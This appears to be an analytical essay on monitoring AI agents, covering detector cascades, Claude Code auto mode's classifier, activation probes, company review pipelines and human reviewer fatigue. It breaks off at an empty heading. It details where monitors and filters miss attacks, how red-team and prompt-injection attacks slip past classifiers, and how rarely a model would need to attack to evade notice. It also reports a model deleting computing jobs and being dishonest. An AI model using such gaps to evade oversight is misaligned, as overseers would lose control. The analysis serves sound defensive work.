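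Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Including unseen attacks makes this better evidence than a retest on the shared ones, since Anthropic could have fixed the classifier's failures on those one by one. But the announcement doesn't give the number of attacks or the new version's false-positive rate. Some of the improvement could come from the new version blocking more overall.

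Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The real rate could be higher or lower. Apollo designed the attacks to get past the classifier, which makes them harder to catch. But openly malicious actions may be easier to recognise than well-meant ones that go slightly too far, and auto mode missed a larger share of the real overeager actions than of the attacks.

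The published results for auto mode vary very widely, though they cover several versions of the product and so are not a controlled comparison.

| Source | Test cases | Missed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ordinary employee traffic | – | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Anthropic | Synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Anthropic | Apollo's attacks, after the fixes | 7% | – |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands planted in a user study | 11% of 1,053 | – |
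| Anthropic | Real overeager actions | 17% of 52 | – |
| Yang and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Ji and colleagues | Ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

A detector's likelihood ratio therefore applies only to a particular kind of case. Medical researchers call a similar problem spectrum bias. A test that separates very sick people from healthy ones may do much worse on patients with mild symptoms.

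An average over all traffic can hide this. Suppose 1% of an organisation's agent actions come from ambiguous requests, and these include all the dangerous actions. Suppose auto mode performs on those requests as it did for Yang and colleagues, and raises no false alarms elsewhere. Its overall false-positive rate would be about 0.37%, close to what Anthropic measured, and its overall likelihood ratio would be about 125. But a crude rule that flagged every action from an ambiguous request would have a likelihood ratio of 100. Among those actions, a flag from auto mode would raise the odds of danger by a factor of only 1.25. A developer would have to measure the error rates on ambiguous requests separately to find this out.

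## What do cascades of cheap and expensive detectors gain?

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every action and a more expensive one only on the actions that the cheap one flags. This makes careful checking affordable, and it can remove most false alarms because both detectors must flag an action to raise an alarm. But the cascade misses more dangerous actions than the first detector would alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to Viola and Jones's 2001 object detector, in which a cheap layer rejected the vast majority of negative examples.

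### The arithmetic of two stages

Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false-positive rate of the first stage. Let $r_2$ and $f_2$ be those of the second stage, measured only on the actions that the first stage passes on. A dangerous action has to get flagged twice to raise an alarm, and so does a harmless one, so both rates multiply:

$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too:

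$$\frac{r}{f} = \frac{r_1}{f_1} \times \frac{r_2}{f_2}$$

If the stages cost $c_1$ and $c_2$ per action, the expected cost per action is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad e = \pi r_1 + (1-\pi) f_1$$

where $e$ is the share of actions that the first stage escalates. When danger is rare, $e$ is almost exactly $f_1$. Suppose the second stage costs 20 times as much as the first, and the first escalates 8.5% of actions. The cascade then costs 2.7 units per action, whereas running the second stage on everything would cost 20.

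Measuring $f_2$ on the escalated actions matters because the two stages' errors may be correlated. Suppose a developer tests the second stage on ordinary traffic and finds that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, while the first stage wrongly flags 10%. If their errors are independent, the cascade's false-positive rate is 0.1%. But if the first stage also wrongly flags every harmless action that the second stage does, the cascade's rate is 1%, the same as the second stage's alone, so adding the first stage saves money but doesn't reduce false alarms.

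Overlap between misses, unlike overlap between false alarms, helps a cascade. If each of two stages independently misses 10% of dangerous actions, the cascade catches 81%. If both miss the same 10%, it catches 90%. The best second detector is therefore one that raises false alarms on different harmless actions from the first and misses no dangerous actions that the first catches.

A second stage cannot recover an action that the first stage has cleared, so $r$ cannot exceed $r_1$. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) states this limit for a cascade in which a language model checks the findings of a web vulnerability scanner. The second stage also lost true alarms because the scanner's report merged 91 detections into about 30 alerts, and a model that gave one verdict per alert had to discard real vulnerabilities along with false detections. The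 best setting for judging whole alerts removed 43% of the false detections and kept 52% of the real vulnerabilities in the test set. Judging each detection separately, with a more specific prompt, removed 48% and kept 62%. Dismissing a cluster of agent flags with a single verdict also risks discarding true alarms.

### Auto mode, stage by stage

Claude Code's auto mode is a cascade whose developer has published error rates for each stage of its classifier. It also has many users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default.

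Allow-rules run first and clear file reads, searches, edits inside the project and anything covered by users' own narrow rules. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and new subagents, goes to the classifier. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code drops any permission known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket shell access. Anthropic explains that otherwise the commands most capable of causing damage would never reach the classifier.

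The classifier first runs a filter that outputs yes or no as a single token, the smallest unit of text a model produces. If the filter flags the action, the model processes the same input again with a different final instruction, which is to reason carefully before deciding. The rest of the prompt is identical, so the system can reuse almost all of the computation from the first pass, and most of the added computation is presumably the reasoning itself.

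| | Filter alone | Filter, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data theft missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Likelihood ratio (overeager actions) | 11 | 208 |
| Precision at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the others. The filter's likelihood ratio is 0.934/0.085, or about 11, and the whole classifier's is 0.83/0.004, or about 208. The reasoning stage therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 19. It clears 95% of the harmless actions that the filter flagged and 11% of the dangerous ones.

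In the hypothetical fleet, the filter alone would raise 850,000 false flags a day. Adding the reasoning stage would reduce that to 40,000, but the system would miss about one more dangerous action a day.

These likelihood ratios are less reliable than they look, because they combine false-positive rates from ordinary tool calls with recall from a separate set of 52 overeager actions. When Ji and colleagues measured both on the same tasks, the ratio was about 1. A miss rate of 6.6% is about three and a half of the 52 cases, so it is presumably an average over several runs. The reasoning stage missed only five or six more.

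In most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the reasoning classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a set of proposed code changes tidied, but hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the history of a shared branch. The filter that answers in one token may have missed fewer dangerous actions because one token leaves little room for mistaken reasoning about consent.

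The allow-rules are also a stage, so the same arithmetic applies to them. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, 91 of the 142 out-of-scope actions (64%) reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier could have caught only 64% of them. The rules barely distinguished these actions from permitted ones, since 69 of the 111 permitted actions (62%) also reached the classifier. However, the test counted only actions that change something, so these figures leave out the reads and searches that the rules clear.

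Auto mode also has a separate scanner that reads the outputs of the agent's tools, such as web pages, and warns the agent if they seem to contain planted instructions. A prompt injection has to get past both this scanner and the classifier, so here the miss rates multiply instead of the recalls. If each layer missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get through. Some independence is plausible because the classifier never reads tool outputs. Willison quotes an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running auto mode. However, the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If attempts within a scenario tend to fail together, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate, rather than the 0.4% it would give for 720 independent attempts. The result also doesn't show how much of the protection came from the models'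 own resistance.

### A second opinion or new evidence?

Both stages of the classifier read the same text, so they share any blind spot caused by information missing from that text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. What it deletes depends on a configuration file in the project. In one workspace it removes only files that the agent can regenerate, and in another it removes the source code. A monitor that sees only the command can't distinguish the two cases, however long it reasons.

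To measure this, they built 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool with harmful code hidden inside it. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks when they ran auto mode with its own rules and two-stage design but with an OpenAI model as the classifier. Another guard, TS-Guard, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the equivalent command in 8.8% of the twins, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Two such detectors in series would still have a likelihood ratio of 1.

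Wu and colleagues propose running each command first in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of what the command did and decides whether to keep the result or undo it. With the report, the model blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of their harmless twins, a likelihood ratio of about 84. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the twins. Asking the model to predict the effects from the files also reduced harm, but it still blocked the same share of twins, presumably because a prediction left it unsure. The drop from 61.8% to 1.0% is not very uncertain, but the ratio of 84 is, because the 1.0% is a single twin.

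The evidence also added little to the average cost per task, which rose from $0.017 to $0.019 in another set of tasks. However, the isolated copy has no network connection, so the method suits local damage better than actions on remote servers. Malicious code could also behave well until it had left the isolated copy, and neither benchmark included an attacker who tried this.

### First stages that read a model's activations

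An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. It also uses different information than a classifier that takes only the text as input.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic built such a cascade to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version used two text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated roughly 10% of conversations. The cost formula gives a total of $1/3 + 0.1$, or 43% of the cost of running the second on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so escalating less would have saved little, and the first stage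 had to become cheaper.

The new version starts with a probe that uses almost no compute, so the cascade's total compute is roughly the share of traffic escalated times the compute of the second stage. In a month-long trial, the probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Compute fell about eightfold from the earlier cascade, as the formula predicts (0.43/0.055). It fell about 40-fold from an older single classifier, although roughly a factor of three of that came from a more efficient second-stage model. On a set of recorded attacks, a cascade of this kind stopped more attacks than the text classifier did alone, with about 100 times less compute.

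Cunningham and colleagues attribute part of this success to errors that overlap less. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is evidence about misses but little evidence about whether the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless conversations. Their system benefits when the detectors miss different attacks because it keeps the probe's score after escalation and bases the final verdict on a weighted average of both scores. Strong evidence from the probe can therefore make up for a weak score from the text classifier.

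Human testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against the new system, compared with five in 569,000 against the earlier cascade. These counts are too small to show that the new system is more robust, but they don't suggest that the savings made it less robust.

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. Only prompts in between go to a language model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade that consulted Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8% of prompts had a lower error score than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. The error score counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The error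 bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for the improvement in accuracy.

Two thresholds change the formulas. Let $f_{\text{high}}$ be the share of harmless items above the upper threshold, $f_{\text{mid}}$ the share between the thresholds, and $f_2$ the second stage's false-positive rate on those in between. Then

$$f = f_{\text{high}} + f_{\text{mid}}\, f_2$$

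Recall has the same form. It can now exceed what the second stage would achieve alone, because the probe can catch attacks that the language model would have classified as harmless. But the false-positive rate can't fall below $f_{\text{high}}$, because the language model doesn't check actions that the probe scores above the upper threshold. To reach 50% precision in the hypothetical fleet, fewer than about 9 in 10 million harmless actions could score above that threshold. When dangerous actions are that rare, it is safer to let the probe clear actions but not flag them without a check by the language model.

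### Do the savings carry over to agents?

Both of these systems detect people misusing a model in conversation. An agent monitor has to recognise a harmful action within a legitimate task, often in a very long transcript, so a developer has to show that a probe still works in that setting.

A probe can fail just because a prompt is long. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in prompts padded with several code repositories. A developer who tested it only on short prompts would not have noticed the problem. A redesigned probe missed only 3% of attacks in the long prompts, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

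*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes on an agent. The probes had to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, would obey a prompt injection it had just read in a tool output. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the injection. Thresholds meant for 10% produced false alarms in 19% to 20% of cases for two related probes. Each case consisted of ten attempts, and a false alarm in any of them counted, which makes the target harder to meet. The model and the test were both small, but a probe that catches 0 of 38 probably has a recall below 8%, and if it were the first stage of a cascade, the whole cascade's recall could be no higher.

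*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding agents that go beyond their instructions, measured the savings from a different cheap stage, which checked each step against 847 fixed text patterns. When the patterns gave a confident verdict either way, that verdict stood. The other 25.8% of steps went to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. This reduced the cost per 1,000 steps from $0.30 to $0.077, a saving of 74%. The saving barely changed when the share of bad trajectories rose from 1% to 20%, because nearly all the steps sent to the model were harmless.

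| | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 1.7 |
| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 |

Compared with running the language model alone, the cascade cost three-quarters less, but its likelihood ratio was nine-tenths lower. The ratio fell because the patterns could flag a step without any check by the language model, and they constantly flagged harmless code. If the patterns could only have cleared steps, the cascade's false-positive rate could not have exceeded the language model's 5.6%. The cascade also raised the alarm within three steps of the violation in only 40% of the bad trajectories it detected, against 89% for the language model alone, mostly because the patterns had fired before anything bad happened.

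The error rates come from 216 synthetic trajectories and may not be stable. On a larger set, built from the same templates as the patterns, the order of the false-positive rates reversed, with 18.6% for the patterns, 25.8% for the cascade and 36.4% for the language model. Felicia and colleagues argue that the smaller set gives the fairer estimate because its incidents were new to the detectors.

At these prices, the saving may not be worth much. Running GPT-4.1-mini on all 10 million of the fleet's daily actions would cost about $3,000 a day, and the cascade would save about $2,200. With Claude Opus 4 as the judge, at $15 per 1,000 steps, checking every action would cost $150,000 a day. A free first stage that escalated 8.5% of actions would reduce this to about $13,000. A cascade is most useful when the last stage is too expensive to run on every action.

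### How many stages are worth having?

If two stages help, more might help further. Suppose each stage passes on 90% of dangerous actions and 1 in 21 harmless ones, roughly as auto mode's reasoning stage does, and suppose every stage performs equally well on whatever reaches it. In the hypothetical fleet, the daily results would be:

| Stages | False flags | Dangerous actions caught (of 10) | Precision |
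|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 476,000 | 9.0 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 22,700 | 8.1 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1,080 | 7.3 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 51 | 6.6 | 11% |
| 5 | 2 | 5.9 | 71% |

With five stages, most flags would be correct, but the cascade would miss four in ten dangerous actions. The assumption behind the table also becomes less believable with each row. The harmless actions that get through three stages are the ones that look most dangerous, so a fourth stage would need evidence that the first three didn't use to clear 95% of them.

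*Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) studied the number of stages in a different setting, where a cheap language model answers questions and passes the ones it is unsure about to a more expensive model. With eight models and five benchmarks, two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and improved it by at most 0.43 percentage points in the rest.

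A simulation suggests why. Bouchard gave each model an artificial confidence score that predicted very well whether that model had answered correctly. Adding a third model then improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Those gains disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard a question was for all the models, even though the scores predicted each model's own errors just as well. The cascade was now escalating many questions that the later models couldn't answer either.

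Monitoring differs from question answering in ways that could favour more stages. Accuracy means little when dangerous actions are rare, so an extra stage is useful if it cuts the remaining false flags by a large factor. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts depended on a crude scan that removed 98% of them before Claude read the rest. The finding about shared difficulty seems likely to apply to monitoring too, though, which suggests adding a stage when it brings new information, such as activations or the observed effects of a command, and not merely because a larger model is available to read the same text.

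### Setting the first threshold

A false positive at the first stage only triggers a run of the second stage, but a missed action is never checked again. When recall matters most, the developer should choose the first threshold using known dangerous cases and accept whatever false-positive rate the compute budget allows. In their cascade of text classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their recorded attacks. The filter in Anthropic's auto mode has no score to adjust, so Anthropic instructed it to lean towards blocking, enough that its recall was higher than that of the reasoning stage.

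The budget puts a limit on how far the threshold can fall. If the developer can spend $B$ per action, the first stage can escalate at most

$$e \leq \frac{B - c_1}{c_2}$$

The developer can measure $e$ directly from live traffic, but measuring recall requires labelled dangerous cases. If the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among $n$ independent dangerous cases, then by the rule of three the first stage will miss at most about $3/n$ of similar cases, with 95% confidence. Fifty-two cases therefore support a recall of at least 94%. This bound holds only for dangers that resemble the test cases, so it is worth also sending the second stage a small random sample of the actions the first stage clears.

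Lowering the threshold also produces more false flags, because the second stage will wrongly flag some of the additional harmless actions it receives. Suppose auto mode's filter could catch 98% of dangerous actions by flagging 17% of harmless ones instead of 8.5%. If the reasoning stage performed as before, the cascade's recall would rise from 83% to 87%, and its false-positive rate would double to 0.8%. The cascade would catch one more dangerous action every two or three days, but each day it would run the reasoning stage 850,000 more times and raise 40,000 more false flags.

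Bouchard derives a rule for deciding when to stop. At the best setting, every threshold gives the same expected gain per unit of further cost. If one threshold gives more than another, the developer should shift spending towards it. For a monitor, the gain would be dangerous actions caught, less some penalty for false flags. In auto mode, the rule probably favours changing the reasoning stage first and the filter second. Auto mode misses 17% of overeager actions, with 6.6 percentage points missed by the filter and the other 10.4 by the reasoning stage. Even a filter that flagged everything would recover less than six points, because the reasoning stage would clear some of the extra actions flagged.

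## What happens when flags reach human reviewers?

Many monitoring cascades end with a person, and people can read only a tiny fraction of what the monitors flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and its staff read about 50. A dangerous action comes to light only if software selects its transcript as one of the few to be read, and a reviewer who may have seen mostly false alarms recognises the action as dangerous.

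### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes two offline monitors for the company's own use of its models. The output monitor reads only what the model writes, including its reasoning. The context monitor also reads the prompt, which for an agent normally contains the earlier part of the session. Both cover most internal users, but the share of traffic they read depends on the type of traffic.

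| Traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output | 100% |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from the most common agent software | Context | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Context | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Context | 0.02% |

The context monitor also reads everything that the output monitor flags. Anthropic's August Risk Report gave these same rates, according to ai.rud.is, though the company had moved the context monitor to a newer model and sampled the last category inconsistently.

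The 25% rate understates how much text the context monitor processes. A session with many actions gives the monitor many chances to process its text, and later prompts usually repeat what happened earlier. By August, about half of the text from common agent software reached the monitor at some point.

Anthropic excluded some non-coding use and any step without a tool call from monitoring, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz argues that every output should have a small random chance of being checked, however harmless it looks. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agent use.

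In April, each monitor flagged about 1% of the exchanges it read. A second stage filtered out common kinds of false positive. It removed 95% of the context monitor's flags, leaving about five for every 10,000 exchanges. Software summarised the remaining cases and picked out the most worrying ones, and researchers read roughly 50 trajectories a week.

Anthropic tested the filter by planting five transcripts from an internal exercise in a day's traffic. The context monitor had flagged all five in a separate test, and the filter let four through to review. With only five cases, the filter's true recall for attacks like these could be from about 28% to 99%. The context monitor's own recall was high in most tests, but it fell sharply against some attacks that testers designed to evade it.

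The pipeline also found real problems, including several of the most important dangerous actions that Mythos Preview took inside the company and some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. But it failed to surface two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but Anthropic says the filter probably dropped them because it focuses on a list of high-risk scenarios, such as sabotaging safety research or planting backdoors in code.

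A filter that removes false positives needs a definition of a true positive. An unauthorised mass deletion is a dangerous action by any ordinary standard, and Anthropic writes that it would have liked to see these two cases. Its filter did well on planted attacks but badly on accidents. The company also changed the filters regularly without measuring the effect on recall, and it had not tested the filter that handles the output monitor's flags.

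By August the filter seems to have become much stricter. According to Mowshowitz, it cut false positives by a factor of about 185, compared with a factor of 20 for removing 95% of flags. It also lost many true positives, including most of them in two of the tests. He thinks this is probably acceptable if the losses are random, since enough cases still get through to reveal a problem. He worries more that the losses might follow a pattern, or that an agent could trick the filter.

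The volume of flags helps explain why the filter is so strict. If 100,000 flags arrive in a week and the filter removes 95%, 5,000 remain, which is 100 times what people read. If it removes all but 1 in 185, about 540 remain, and the software still has to select roughly one in 11 of those for a person to read. These figures come from different months, so the result is rough. Reading all 100,000 that week would take more than 200 full-time reviewers at the rate Erbacher assumed for network analysts, 12 alarms an hour, and an agent's transcript probably takes longer to read than a network alarm.

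Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that this volume leaves reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping AI work and handing the review to more AI agents. They calculate that people at Anthropic read about 0.0001% of agent activity, or less. That fraction, by itself, is weak evidence about safety, because reviewers could read that little and still see every dangerous transcript if the software put them all among the 50.

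### OpenAI's pipeline

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. The monitor, which then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, had access to the whole conversation, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. More serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in five months, which went to the company's safety oversight and security incident teams, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. That is about 46 a week, so people at the two companies seem to handle similar numbers of cases, though many of OpenAI's alerts came from its own deliberate tests.

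With so few alerts, OpenAI's staff can review each one, but the queue would be just as short if the monitor missed most dangerous actions. The 99.9% figure also applies only to coding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) repeats OpenAI's figure but criticizes developers for not disclosing what fraction of all internal agent activity they monitor.

The 30 minutes is how long a case takes to reach a person, who then has to read it and decide what to do. The agent may keep working in the meantime. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent continues while a reviewer considers its action, later steps may already depend on that action by the time the reviewer rejects it. Half an hour is fast enough to catch an agent that is slowly copying files, but not to stop one that deletes a database in a single command.

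### Recall from end to end

What matters to a company is the chance that a dangerous transcript ends with a person recognising it. That chance is a product:

$$R = c \times r_1 \times r_2 \times h$$

Here $c$ is coverage, $r_1$ is the monitor's recall, $r_2$ is the share of correctly flagged transcripts that the later filters pass to a person, and $h$ is the share of those that the reviewer recognises as dangerous. Each rate has to apply to the cases the previous step passed on.

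In this invented example, a company's agents produce 100 dangerous transcripts.

| Step | Share that gets through | Dangerous transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor reads the transcript | 80% | 80 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 72 |
| The filters pass it to a person | 80% | 58 |
| The reviewer recognises it | 70% | 40 |

The company could truthfully publish a recall of 90% for its monitor, yet its staff would miss 60 of the 100. Raising the monitor's recall to 99% would increase the number caught only from 40 to 44, while improving the reviewers from 70% to 90% would increase it to 52.

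Multiplying rates from separate tests can also underestimate the share of dangerous actions caught by the whole process. The software tends to miss subtle cases, so the ones it passes on are easier to recognise, and a reviewer who recognises 70% of a mixed set might recognise 85% of them. Measuring the overall rate requires putting test cases in at the start and counting how many the reviewers recognise at the end.

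GovAI argues that outsiders can't calculate this product from the published figures. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, it says, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also gives little weight to OpenAI's comparison with employees' own reports, because employees may notice only obvious cases. The criticism of Anthropic is slightly too strong. The test with five planted transcripts did measure the filter, and the August report evidently contained more such figures, although neither measured $h$.

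GovAI wants companies to publish the fraction of outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, the fraction of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the fraction of those that reviewers escalate. The product of these fractions is $R$. GovAI also says the synthetic attacks must resemble real ones, because otherwise the last two fractions are uninformative. Companies may not want to publish all of this, since a future model could learn from it where the gaps are, and Anthropic already withholds its monitors' worst weaknesses for that reason. *Embedded Assessments* suggests avoiding this problem by having outside evaluators work inside the company and check its coverage, accuracy and escalation directly.

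GovAI also asks for the time between an attack and its detection, which $R$ leaves out. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office noted that the earliest break-in the company had disclosed by then happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The January incident that surfaced in August went unnoticed for about seven months. Because $c$ was close to zero for this traffic, better filters and more attentive reviewers would have made no difference.

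When Anthropic's staff find strange behaviour, they report it on the company's internal messaging system, and colleagues then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. The company says it is less likely to pursue failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. It hasn't evaluated how well these investigations work, and it expects them to catch blatant misalignment more reliably than subtle cases.

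### Is one catch enough?

A company doesn't need to catch every attack to learn that a model is dangerous. If a model attacks $k$ times and the chances of detection are independent, the chance of catching it at least once is

$$1 - (1-R)^k$$

With the invented $R$ of 40%, the chance of catching at least one attack is 64% for two attacks and 92% for five. Anthropic relies on this argument. It expects that a model that attacked at all would do so more than once, so a pipeline with imperfect recall would still produce evidence.

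Anthropic supports this expectation with a calculation. Suppose a model attacks with the same probability at each of many good opportunities, and sets that probability to maximize its chance of attacking exactly once. That chance is still only about 37%, so the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

This is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because the model never attacks in another 37% of cases and attacks twice or more in only 26%. If it attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it does so only once. The calculation assumes an unusually restrained model, and one that attacked more freely would give the reviewers more chances to catch it. But the detection formula is also optimistic, because a filter that drops one attack for falling outside the listed scenarios will probably drop the next one of the same kind.

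### Do people stop dangerous commands?

The largest published test of human reviewers in this setting comes from Anthropic, which used it to justify making auto mode the default. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

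Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two stopped the command, and the other cells of the table follow from the totals.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| The person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught hardly anything that the classifier missed. If either could have stopped a command, adding the testers would have raised recall from 89.0% to 89.6%. If a person had needed to confirm every block, and had paid no more attention than these testers did, recall would have fallen to 13%. Reviewers of flagged transcripts should do much better, because they know a monitor has already flagged something.

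The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may reflect which testers got that far. People who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic's article doesn't say whether the vendor randomized the dangerous command's position.

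The testers in the study also had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have approved commands they would have refused on their own machines. The study reports no error rate for harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Real users reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their decisions had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5, compared with about 220 for auto mode at the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured on employee traffic. Both ratios combine results from different groups, but the gap is large enough that the ranking is probably right for commands as blatant as these.

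Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker, because users chose which mode to work in and the pipeline may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons.

### When every command raises an alarm

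A permission prompt works like a monitor that flags nearly every command it isn't told to ignore. Almost all of its alarms are false, and users approve 97% of them. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9%. The 97% approval rate alone is therefore not enough to show that many people click without reading, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do.

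Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Axelsson assumed that operators would stop responding to an alarm that was usually false, but many of these users went further and disabled the prompts.

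Users do pay attention to some requests. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Part of the difference must be that people often want a different plan but seldom have an opinion about a file listing. But plans also arrive less often, cover more, and present a question that the user can answer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that an alert name the outcome at stake, ask something the reader can answer in one line, list the options with a recommendation, and explain why the system can't decide by itself. Its test of an alert is whether engineers learn to ignore it. However, a tired reviewer may simply accept the alert's recommendation, and then the human step adds almost nothing to the recall of the software that wrote it.

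### People miss what they rarely see

Even fresh and careful people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task in which they looked for tools among other objects. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in 10 contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did.

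The effect also appears in experts doing their normal jobs. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists from the service read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

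Wolfe and colleagues concluded in a 2007 paper, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, that when targets were rare, people could still distinguish them from other objects just as well but were less willing to report one. By Bayes' rule this is partly sensible, because the same ambiguous shadow is less likely to be a tumour where tumours are rare. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should therefore demand more evidence. But a missed attack usually does far more damage than an unnecessary second look, and in those cases the same caution is harmful.

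People searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. The effect may not be the same size for transcripts, because a reviewer can reread a transcript, look up a command or ask a colleague. In Layman and Roden's experiment with security alarms, recall held up even when only 14% of the alarms were real, although the sessions were short. The experiments in which detection did suffer mostly used much rarer targets, around 1%.

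Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what share of the cases its reviewers read turn out to be real, so it is hard to tell which of these experiments resembles their work. If the share is near 1%, a stricter filter could raise end-to-end recall even though it discards more true flags. For example, if a loose filter keeps 90% of the true flags and one in 100 of the cases it passes on is real, reviewers who behave like Wolfe's volunteers would recognise 70% of the real ones, for an end-to-end recall of 63%. If a strict filter keeps only 75% of the true flags but half of the cases it passes on are real, the reviewers would recognise 93% of the real ones, and end-to-end recall would rise to 70%. This may partly justify Anthropic's 185-fold filter, though not where it lost most of the true positives, since even perfect reviewers couldn't recover those.

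### Correct flags that people dismissed

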